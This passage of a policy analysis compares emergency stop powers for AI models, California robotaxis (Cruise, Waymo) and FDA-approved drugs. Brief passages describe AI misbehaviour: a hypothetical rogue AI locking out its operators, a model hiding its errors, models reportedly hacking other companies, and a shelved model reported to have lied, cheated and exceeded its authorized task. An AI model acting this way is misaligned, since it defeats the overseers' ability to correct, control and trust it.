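Attackers might also use the off switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. The essay argues that a mandated switch would not solve this problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. It recommends testing, security by design and resilience instead.

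Luke O'Grady, a cybersecurity analyst, argues in CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that a mandated switch is a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, a successful attack on the switch could disrupt all of them.

O'Grady's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. The next year, Matt Blaze of AT&T found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. O'Grady concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip threatened privacy whereas an off switch threatens availability. The comparison is weaker than this concession suggests, because the equivalent flaw in AI would be a switch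 that fails when officials need it, rather than one that outsiders can pull.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out the government's order itself, so attackers would gain no direct control over the model, but they might forge an order. A company with little time to comply could be tempted to skip verifying it, so the law should provide a quick way to confirm that an order is genuine.

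The security argument against switches built into hardware is much stronger. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data center chips could stop working unless a message arrived from the authorities every minute. An attacker could shut down the chips by blocking the message, without having to forge anything. Such a system would work even if a rogue AI had locked out its operators, but a failure in one government office could take hospitals' AI services offline across the country.

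### Open-weight and foreign models

Stopping a hosted American model may send its users to models that no US agency can recall. American developers were already at a disadvantage on price. R&D World reported that by June 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million tokens (roughly word fragments) of output for its open model V4-Pro, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A customer who switches to an open model during a shutdown and saves that much may never come back. Foreign governments may also prefer a model that Washington cannot turn off.

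Other countries face the opposite problem. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reported that in September the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The quotation in the title ends with "created in the US."

Maldonado would therefore require officials to show that a dangerous capability is not already available in an open or foreign model before they restrict an American one. That test makes sense when the danger is what users can learn or do with a model, because withdrawing a hosted model doesn't protect anyone if an attacker can get the same working exploit from a model that is free to download.

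Maldonado's test makes much less sense when the danger is the model's own behavior or a fault in the service. Suppose the dose-checking service runs on a model that has begun to hide its errors. The service might fail the test because other models can also calculate doses, but officials would want to move patients to one of those models. Rep. Lieu made a related point in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), arguing that advanced closed-weight models, whose parameters their developers keep private, were "already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies. A power that applied only to those models would still have covered that danger.

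Displacement is also a better reason to make stops predictable than to make them weak. Customers may tolerate a short restriction with published conditions for lifting it, as airlines tolerate the grounding of an aircraft. They are more likely to leave if they cannot tell when the next shutdown will come or how long it will last.

### Whether companies will stop themselves

The government would seldom need to act if developers withdrew dangerous models on their own, which they can do quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that OpenAI has separate takedown and emergency procedures for its public services. It is harder to know whether a developer would use such procedures on a profitable model.

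On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorized task and how it reported its own actions.

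OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will give up a release because of its own tests. No agency ordered the cancellation, although OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The decision provides little evidence of how a developer would treat a model already in use. Nobody had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI could therefore cancel the new model without cutting off any customers. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face breach, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*,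 but that pause also left its existing products available.

Companies have withdrawn AI products that people were using. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. In both cases the fault was public and embarrassing, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready. A developer has less reason to act when only its own staff know about the problem and a shutdown would cost it billions.

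Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 4, 2026) called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. Favaro and Clark worried that models might soon design their own successors with little human involvement. The report did not promise that Anthropic would pause alone, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* observed. Without global coordination, less cautious developers could use the pause to catch up, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*.

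Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives because the proposal came days after the company filed confidentially to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Customers could keep using the current model during a pause in development, since only work on its successor would stop. But the report's reasoning about competition also applies to deployed models, because a company that withdraws its model when rivals don't may lose customers to them. In September, Clark went further and suggested mandatory kill switches, Hall reported.

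Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a switch, even where one is trivial to build. OpenAI's staff had an experiment to finish when they let their test continue after the June warning. ControlAI, which campaigns for powers to stop AI systems, adds in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that an outsider who notices a danger might need hours or days to find the right people at a company and persuade them to act. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), if the company still refused, officials could not lawfully cut the power to its servers quickly. The realistic route would be through the courts.

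## Whether divided authority delays a stop, and what California's robotaxis show

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the robotaxi company Cruise 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026, the DMV barred another robotaxi company, Waymo, from the state's freeways six days after three of its cars drove into a construction zone. Both companies also needed permission from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry paying passengers. This divided authority explains little of the delay in either case. It has slowed approvals much more and could also slow restarts.

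### Who permits a robotaxi and who can stop one

The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. A company tells the DMV where and in what conditions its cars can drive (their "operational design domain"). The DMV issues a permit if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the company needs further approval before expanding to another area.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must hold a DMV permit, insure its cars and write a passenger safety plan, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The plan covers, for example, how riders find the right car, how they contact the company during a trip, and what happens if somebody hostile approaches. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, but their staff can approve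 later changes to the plan.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversees recalls and collects crash reports from companies nationwide, but it doesn't issue permits for robotaxi services.

Cities control neither permit, although they are often the first to hear about problems. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. The CPUC approved the plan that August. When San Diego's transit agency warned in 2026 that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks, CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for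 safe driving on public roads. The transit agency also wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came to their communities, and the staff told it to raise that in a separate proceeding on general policy.

Under a 2020 CPUC decision, the CPUC's permission for driverless service lapses automatically when the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, as Baker (2026) explains in *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal by one of the commissioners. This rule saves little time, because a car can't legally drive itself on a public road without a DMV permit, and the DMV's order would therefore stop the service even if the CPUC's permission stayed in force.

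The link apparently works in only one direction. If the CPUC suspended a company for failing to protect riders from assault, the company could keep its cars on the road but could not carry paying passengers. That makes sense when the danger is inside the car. But if CPUC staff discovered a fault in how the cars drive, they would have to persuade the DMV to act, because the CPUC could stop only the passenger service and the cars would still be driving among pedestrians.

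The DMV can therefore stop a service alone, but starting one takes both agencies. Waymo has expanded its paid driverless service in California three times since its first approval, and each time the DMV agreed well before the CPUC did:

| Expansion | DMV approved | Waymo applied to CPUC | CPUC staff approved | Days between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 50 |
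| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 63 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 266 |

Waymo caused part of the last delay. It took 68 days to apply and another 14 to answer the CPUC's request for more information. The request was about children riding alone and riders' safety during major disruptions, which a review of the cars' driving might easily have missed. The second review therefore had some value, but it delayed paid rides by almost nine months in a service that the DMV considered safe enough.

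### Why Cruise's suspension took 22 days

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand its paid service to 24 hours a day. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. It considered both too drastic, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet.

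On October 2, at about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them a video of the accident. The footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, which its order does not name. It asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on October 13.

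On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for commercial driverless service. It also suspended a second permit, for driverless testing, but let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The 22 days divide fairly neatly into the stages of a stop:

| Stage | Dates in October 2023 | Days | Could a single agency have been faster? |
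|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the accident | 2 to 3 | 1 | No |
| Getting the full video | 3 to 13 | 10 | Possibly |
| Deciding | 13 to 24 | 11 | Probably not |
| Putting the order into effect | 24 | 0 | No |

Half of the delay came after the DMV had the full video. The DMV did not need the CPUC's consent, and its order does not mention waiting for anyone. The DMV based the order on findings that Cruise's cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, and the missing footage supported both. The DMV may have spent the time preparing for a challenge, since Cruise had five days to request a hearing and the DMV would have had to hold it within 21 days of a request. But a request would not have delayed the suspension, so the DMV could have issued the order first and prepared its case afterward.

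Cruise was mainly responsible for the 10 days before that. The division between agencies could have added to that delay only if the other agency knew about the second movement for some time before it told the DMV. The order does not say when they spoke, so the division could have added anywhere from a few hours to several days. At least 12 of the 22 days would probably have passed even if a single agency had held every power.

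Divided authority may even have shortened the delay, because a single agency that had seen only Cruise's edited account might have taken much longer to discover what was missing. To correct the record, the other agency needed only better information and a willingness to share it, not power over Cruise's permits. The case therefore provides clearer support for having several bodies investigate an accident than for giving several bodies the power to order a stop.

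The state's reporting rules made it easier for Cruise to control what the DMV knew. At the time, companies had to send the DMV crash reports only for cars operating under a testing permit. They generally reported crashes in commercial service too, but only federal rules required this. The DMV's April 2026 rules require crash reports in the federal format under every type of permit, even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

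The voluntary fleet cut probably limited the danger more than a somewhat faster decision would have. If accidents rise in proportion to the number of cars on the road, half a fleet causes about as many in 22 days as a full fleet does in 11. But every remaining car could still make the same mistake after a collision, and Cruise could have refused the cut, leaving the DMV to choose between a full suspension and nothing.

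The Assembly's paper states that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit, but the order suspended it "until" Cruise showed that it had corrected the deficiencies. The order set no deadline for either Cruise or the DMV. Cruise never regained its permission to operate without a human driver. Its owner, General Motors, announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the business, and Cruise did not return as a passenger service. An open-ended suspension can therefore become as permanent as a revocation, even though it requires less procedure.

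### Who decides when service resumes

If the DMV had reinstated Cruise, the company might not have known whether it could start selling rides again, because the CPUC's decisions differ on this. The 2018 decision, which covers pilot programs, requires the commission to determine that it is safe to resume once the DMV has restored a company's permit. The 2020 decision, which covers full commercial service, keeps the CPUC's permission suspended until the DMV acts, but doesn't specify whether the permission then returns automatically or the CPUC has to restore it.

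On September 4, 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a procedure for restoring a company's CPUC permission after a suspension. Once the company regained its DMV permit, it would send CPUC staff proof of the permit and evidence that it had resolved the problem behind the suspension. Staff could then restore its permission, or refer the case to the commissioners if it involved a serious factual dispute or a new policy question. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners adopt it, and the earliest they could vote was October 8.

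Baker's procedure resembles the rule that any agency can stop a system but its approver must agree to a restart, except that it requires two approvers to agree, one after the other. The passage on reinstatement sets no deadline for CPUC staff. If the repair significantly changed how the company protected its passengers, the company would also have to submit a new safety plan through the procedure Waymo used for its expansions. Staff took 42, 54 and 198 days to approve Waymo's plans after receiving them. A company could therefore satisfy the DMV that its cars were safe and still wait months to carry passengers.

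It is also unclear what CPUC staff would add when the original problem was a driving fault. In August 2026, they told San Diego's transit agency that road safety was the DMV's job. A month later, Baker proposed that the same staff receive evidence that such a fault had been fixed. They could repeat the DMV's assessment without the DMV's expertise, or accept its conclusion, which would make the second approval a formality.

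Companies, local agencies and unions proposed different rules for reinstatement after a suspension. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wanted the CPUC's permission for pilot programs to return automatically if the suspension was unrelated to passengers' safety. Waymo wanted staff to handle most reinstatements and commissioners to handle only unusual cases. San Francisco's transportation agency and its airport would have let staff restore only pilot programs with a safety driver, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading anyone. Several union locals wanted state and local agencies to approve a restart as well.

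Cruise's incomplete video is a good reason to have a second agency check in some cases. A company that has misled one regulator may mislead it again about the repair, and another agency with its own sources has a better chance of noticing. This argument does not apply when a company honestly reports an ordinary software fault. A reasonable compromise would restore the CPUC's permission a week or two after the DMV's, unless staff identified a specific danger to passengers or evidence of deception.

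Restarts can also be slow when only one agency is involved. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that had shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds earlier. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the correction. Yet the DMV did not restore the permit until late 2022, according to the Assembly's paper, and then required a safety driver. The agencies may have been judging different things, since NHTSA had to decide whether the company had repaired three recalled cars and the DMV had to decide whether to trust it to test more cars on public roads.

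### The San Francisco blackout and the two-minute rule

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. At about 5 p.m., these requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and reopened most of it the next day.

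Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The number exaggerates the disruption somewhat because it includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, and more than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and they waited on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that it take its cars off the streets.

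The city could see which streets were blocked but had no legal power to clear them of robotaxis. The DMV could suspend Waymo's permit, but that was far too broad for the problem because it would also have halted Waymo's commercial driverless service in Los Angeles and Silicon Valley. So the decision fell to Waymo, which took about an hour to make it after requests surged. Although that is fast by the standards of a government agency, it is slow when a stationary car is blocking an ambulance.

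California had already passed a law for this kind of problem, AB 1777 (2024), which authorizes emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area. The DMV put it into effect with new rules in April 2026. When a company receives an official's message, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area, and no other cars may enter until the incident is over (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Since July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a closed zone.

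Fire chiefs don't approve robotaxis, but they can now stop one without asking the DMV. This is a small-scale example of a separate emergency authority, and it avoids two of the problems that such an authority usually creates. A mistaken order does little harm because it covers a limited area for a limited time. Agencies also have no reason to dispute who decides on a restart, because the restriction ends with the incident.

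The rule might still have worked poorly in the blackout. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car waiting for a remote worker at a dark intersection may be unable to follow that instruction. During the outage, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and ordering many of them out at once could have added to the congestion. The emergency may also affect the company itself. Waymo had begun recalling cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its facilities were losing power.

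Another part of AB 1777 repeats the weakness that the Cruise case exposed. Police can now write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear how they could check that the notice had arrived. The DMV had to learn from another agency what Cruise had left out, so it should not rely on companies to report their own violations. Sending each notice directly to the DMV would cost almost nothing.

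The DMV had similar trouble finding out about stalled cars. Before the new rules, it learned of them only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each stalled car blocked traffic, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once.

### Keeping Waymo off the freeways

The April rules also gave the DMV the options it had lacked with Cruise. It can now reduce a company's fleet in a given area, limit its hours or speed, keep it off certain types of road or out of bad weather, or require a human in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it has fixed the problem.

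Waymo's freeway driving soon gave the DMV a reason to use its powers. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Bay Area. Within days, the company announced that it was suspending freeway rides there and in Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). In June, after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, it filed a voluntary recall with NHTSA for nearly 4,000 vehicles (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The recall consisted of a software update, and the cars were to stay off freeways until they received it. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days (*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

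The problem continued after the repair. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, its spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

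MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. A full suspension would have been much more disruptive for the public, since Waymo was already providing more than a million rides a month in California in September 2025.

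The order took 16 days less than Cruise's suspension. The same two agencies shared authority over both companies, so divided authority cannot explain the difference. This time the DMV did not have to wait for a missing video, and the Highway Patrol had seen one of the incidents itself. Waymo had also failed to fix a known fault, which made the danger easier to prove. The milder remedy probably helped too, because officials need less evidence to justify closing one type of road to robotaxis than to shut down a whole service. Two cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

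The freeway ban was also more targeted than Cruise's fleet cut. It removed Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly failed and where a mistake at high speed could kill a construction worker. The DMV could be this specific because the incidents had a clear pattern. The same software may still struggle to recognize lanes closed for roadworks on city streets, although collisions there are less dangerous because traffic is slower.

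The CPUC did not need to act for the ban to take effect, since Waymo cannot sell a driverless ride on a road where the DMV forbids driverless driving. The CPUC's role in a restart is less clear. The automatic link between the permits applies when the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, but the ban is only a restriction. Baker's procedure likewise covers suspended permissions. If the DMV lifts the ban, the CPUC could treat freeways as part of the service it has already approved, or as an expansion that requires an updated safety plan. It should decide which before Waymo is ready to return, because requiring an updated plan could delay the return by months.

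The California DMV has no authority outside the state, so Waymo decided whether to stop elsewhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company also paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance." This made Phoenix, Miami and Austin safer, although officials there had not ordered a pause. A company with less to lose in California might have kept driving elsewhere. NHTSA can address a defect nationwide, but that summer's recall came about a month after the May 18 incidents, when Waymo had already taken its cars off the freeways.

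The DMV's finding would have been more useful to other states if published immediately. The DMV announced the restriction on November 17, six days after it took effect. An Arizona official who saw the video from Interstate 280 during those six days would not have known that California had already found an imminent hazard.

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. To regain freeway access, it must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requires more than repairing the fault behind the latest incident, which makes sense after a repair that lasted about three months. As of November 18, the DMV had given no timetable for a decision.

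## Whether an agency will halt what it approved, and what drug suspensions and recalls show

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's robotaxis even though it had issued the company's permit. Supporters of a separate emergency authority expect most approvers to be more reluctant. Medicines are a better test of this than robotaxis because regulators have approved thousands of them and withdrawn hundreds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sometimes taken years to remove a dangerous or useless drug. But it did not always have the power to act faster, and the evidence was sometimes ambiguous, so reluctance explains only part of the delay.

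### Why only the Health Secretary can suspend a drug at once

The U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) requires a company to have an approved application before it sells a new drug across state lines. The act gives the power to approve applications to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who has delegated it to the head of the FDA, an agency within the department (FDA, *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs*, 2023).

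The FDA can also withdraw an approval, but section 505(e) of the act requires it to first give the maker notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must then find, for example, that the drug is unsafe, that substantial evidence of its effectiveness is lacking, or that the application contained a false statement. The maker can normally keep selling the drug in the meantime.

Section 505(e) also contains an emergency power, which Congress added in 1962. A Secretary who finds an "imminent hazard to the public health" can suspend an approval immediately and offer the maker an expedited hearing afterward. Because the act forbids the Secretary to delegate this power, the agency that approved a drug cannot suspend it in an emergency, and the official who can has usually had no part in approving it. The Secretary and the agency are not very independent of each other, though, because the Secretary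 is the FDA commissioner's boss and depends on FDA staff for evidence.

Under the federal regulations on eCFR, when the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspends a drug as an imminent hazard, its generic versions lose their approval for the same period. In some circumstances the FDA can also suspend generics itself while it works on a permanent withdrawal, but it cannot do this to the original drug.

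### Phenformin

In 1977, Health Secretary Joseph Califano used the emergency power against phenformin, a pill that controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes. It could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Forsham v. Califano* (1977):

| Date in 1977 | Event | Days since the petition |
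|---|---|---|
| April 22 | The Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned Califano to suspend phenformin | 0 |
| April 29 | Califano asked the FDA for its views | 7 |
| May 6 | The FDA began an ordinary withdrawal | 14 |
| May 13 | The FDA held a public hearing on the petition | 21 |
| July 18 | The FDA sent Califano the last of its analysis | 87 |
| July 25 | Califano suspended the drug's approval | 94 |
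| October 23 | General sales had to end | 184 |

The FDA estimated that phenformin was killing 4 to 60 patients a month, and that an ordinary withdrawal could take another 6 to 12 months. Even so, Califano allowed 90 days for patients to change treatment. At that rate, 12 to 180 people would have died during those 90 days, though use of the drug presumably fell. He also let a small number of patients keep taking the drug if its benefits outweighed the risks for them.

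Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the order, arguing that the hazard could not be imminent because much of the data had long been available. Judge Corcoran held that a hazard could be imminent without being a crisis, as long as serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could end. He also accepted the gradual phase-out, because the act provides that the Secretary "may" suspend an approval immediately, not that he must. On October 21, two days before sales were to end, the court refused to block the order. But it also refused to decide the whole case in the government's favor, because the two sides still disagreed about important facts.

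Dividing authority between Califano and the FDA delayed the decision by about two weeks. Califano took one week to refer the petition to the FDA and another to decide after receiving its last report. The FDA spent most of the remaining time collecting and re-examining evidence, which a single agency would also have had to do.

The months before the petition look worse for the FDA. In October 1976 its outside advisers unanimously recommended removing phenformin from the market, but the agency did not begin a withdrawal until two weeks after the petition arrived. It may have been waiting to see whether a label change in January would reduce the danger, or it might not have acted without the petition. Once it began the withdrawal, however, it did not defend its approval, and the death estimates Califano relied on came from its own drug bureau.

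Nobody had used the emergency power before. Phenformin may still be the only drug to which a Secretary has applied it.

### What the FDA can order makers to recall

Suspending an approval stops sales, but retrieving pills from pharmacies and homes requires a recall. The FDA's power to order one depends on the product. The table follows the 2021 edition of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, except for cosmetics. Congress added a recall power for cosmetics later, according to the FDA's cosmetics policy.

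| Product | Can the FDA order a recall? | Finding required |
|---|---|---|
| Food other than infant formula | Yes | Reasonable probability of a violation that will cause serious harm or death |
| Infant formula | The maker must recall it once the FDA makes the finding | Formula that breaks the rules and presents a risk to health |
| Medical devices | Yes | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
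| Cosmetics | Yes, if the company refuses to act | Reasonable probability of a violation that will cause serious harm or death |
| Tobacco products | Yes, after a halt to distribution and the offer of a hearing | Reasonable probability of an unusual defect that would cause serious harm or death |
| Vaccines and other biological products | Yes, for a batch or other quantity | Imminent or substantial hazard |
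| Human cells and tissues | Yes | Contamination, or a breach of the rules against spreading disease |
| Controlled substances, such as opioids | Yes, after a halt to distribution | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Other drugs | No, it can only request one | No statutory finding |

If the dose-checking service counted as a medical device, the FDA could order its recall. The agency could also order a recall of lipstick, but not of contaminated eye drops. When Rep. Frank Pallone raised such a case at a congressional hearing, Patrizia Cavazzoni, then the head of the FDA's drug center, confirmed that the agency had no power to order drug recalls, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA Official Laments to Congress That Drug Recall Decisions Rely on Foreign Labs*.

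Before the FDA formally requests a recall, its staff discuss one with the company informally. If that fails, several offices and the agency's lawyers review the case, and a senior official signs the request letter. By then the FDA generally has enough evidence to seek a seizure or a court injunction, so it can threaten the company with these harsher measures.

Most companies comply with recall requests, but the Office of Rep. Rosa DeLauro's *DeLauro Celebrates FDA Mandatory Drug Recall Authority* describes exceptions. One maker refused to recall homeopathic teething tablets after more than 400 reports of harm to children, including deaths, and the tablets stayed in people's homes. The recall provision DeLauro celebrated passed the House but did not become law. LegiPlex's *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes a new bill that would let the FDA order recalls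 of all drugs, not only controlled substances. The bill went to a House committee in March. It was not among the FDA bills that had advanced by early August, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026).

### Vioxx and the FDA's safety office

Critics who think approvers defend their approvals often cite Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, a trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA and Merck did not agree on a stronger label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found roughly twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo.

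The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* describes a Senate hearing held that November. The main witness against the FDA was David Graham, a scientist in the agency's own Office of Drug Safety. He testified that the officials who approved a drug tended to respond to later safety problems with denial.

The FDA then asked the Institute of Medicine to examine the whole system. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006, dealt with the relationship between two offices. The Office of New Drugs reviewed applications and decided what to do about problems that emerged after approval. The Office of Drug Safety studied those problems but could only advise. According to the trade magazine MM&M, the institute found "fierce disagreements" between the offices and relative neglect of drugs already on the market. This arrangement was weaker than the internal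 separation that supporters of a single regulator propose, because the monitoring office could not act without the approvers.

The institute wanted the two offices to share authority over safety decisions after approval. That could give the safety office more influence, but it could also give each office a veto. The institute's committee also warned that a separate safety center might become necessary if its reforms fell short, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*. The FDA blamed a lack of money for its delay in giving the safety office more responsibility, but Congress's auditors thought the agency needed a deadline.

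Vioxx is weaker evidence of reluctance than Graham's testimony suggests. Until the placebo trial, nobody could be sure whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The FDA also could not order label changes until Congress gave it that power in September 2007, so it had to negotiate with Merck or threaten to withdraw the drug. Reluctance may still have slowed the negotiations, but a less reluctant agency would also have lacked the power to order a label change.

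### Makena

Makena, a weekly injection meant to prevent premature births, shows how long a withdrawal can take even when the agency that approved the drug wants it withdrawn. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 under "accelerated approval," which lets a company sell a drug on promising early evidence while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The results of that trial, available in 2019, showed no benefit. That October, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to remove the drug, and a year later the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing it.

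The maker used its legal right to request a hearing, which the FDA did not hold until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for removal, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. Both sides then had until March to file further arguments. On April 6, 2023, the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew Makena and eight generic versions, as FDA (2023) announced in the Federal Register. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In all earlier cases, the makers had withdrawn their drugs once they knew an order was coming.

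The drug Makena stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA's drug center (CDER) decided it should be withdrawn. Although the center had approved the drug, it argued for withdrawal throughout, including in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). The hearing process caused most of the delay. The Health Secretary's emergency power would have been hard to use because Makena's main problem was that it did not work. It could cause blood clots and depression, but the FDA did not describe it as an urgent threat to life.

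A frontier model is unlikely to be withdrawn for lack of benefit, but the case shows the danger of allowing too much procedure before a withdrawal. The hearing did not change the outcome, and in the meantime women kept taking a drug with risks and no proven benefit. In December 2022, Congress simplified the procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval, too late to speed up this case.

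### Elevidys

In July 2025, Sarepta Therapeutics openly refused to stop selling Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and Sarepta had stopped supplying it to such patients. A third person then died after receiving an experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same virus to carry genes into the body.

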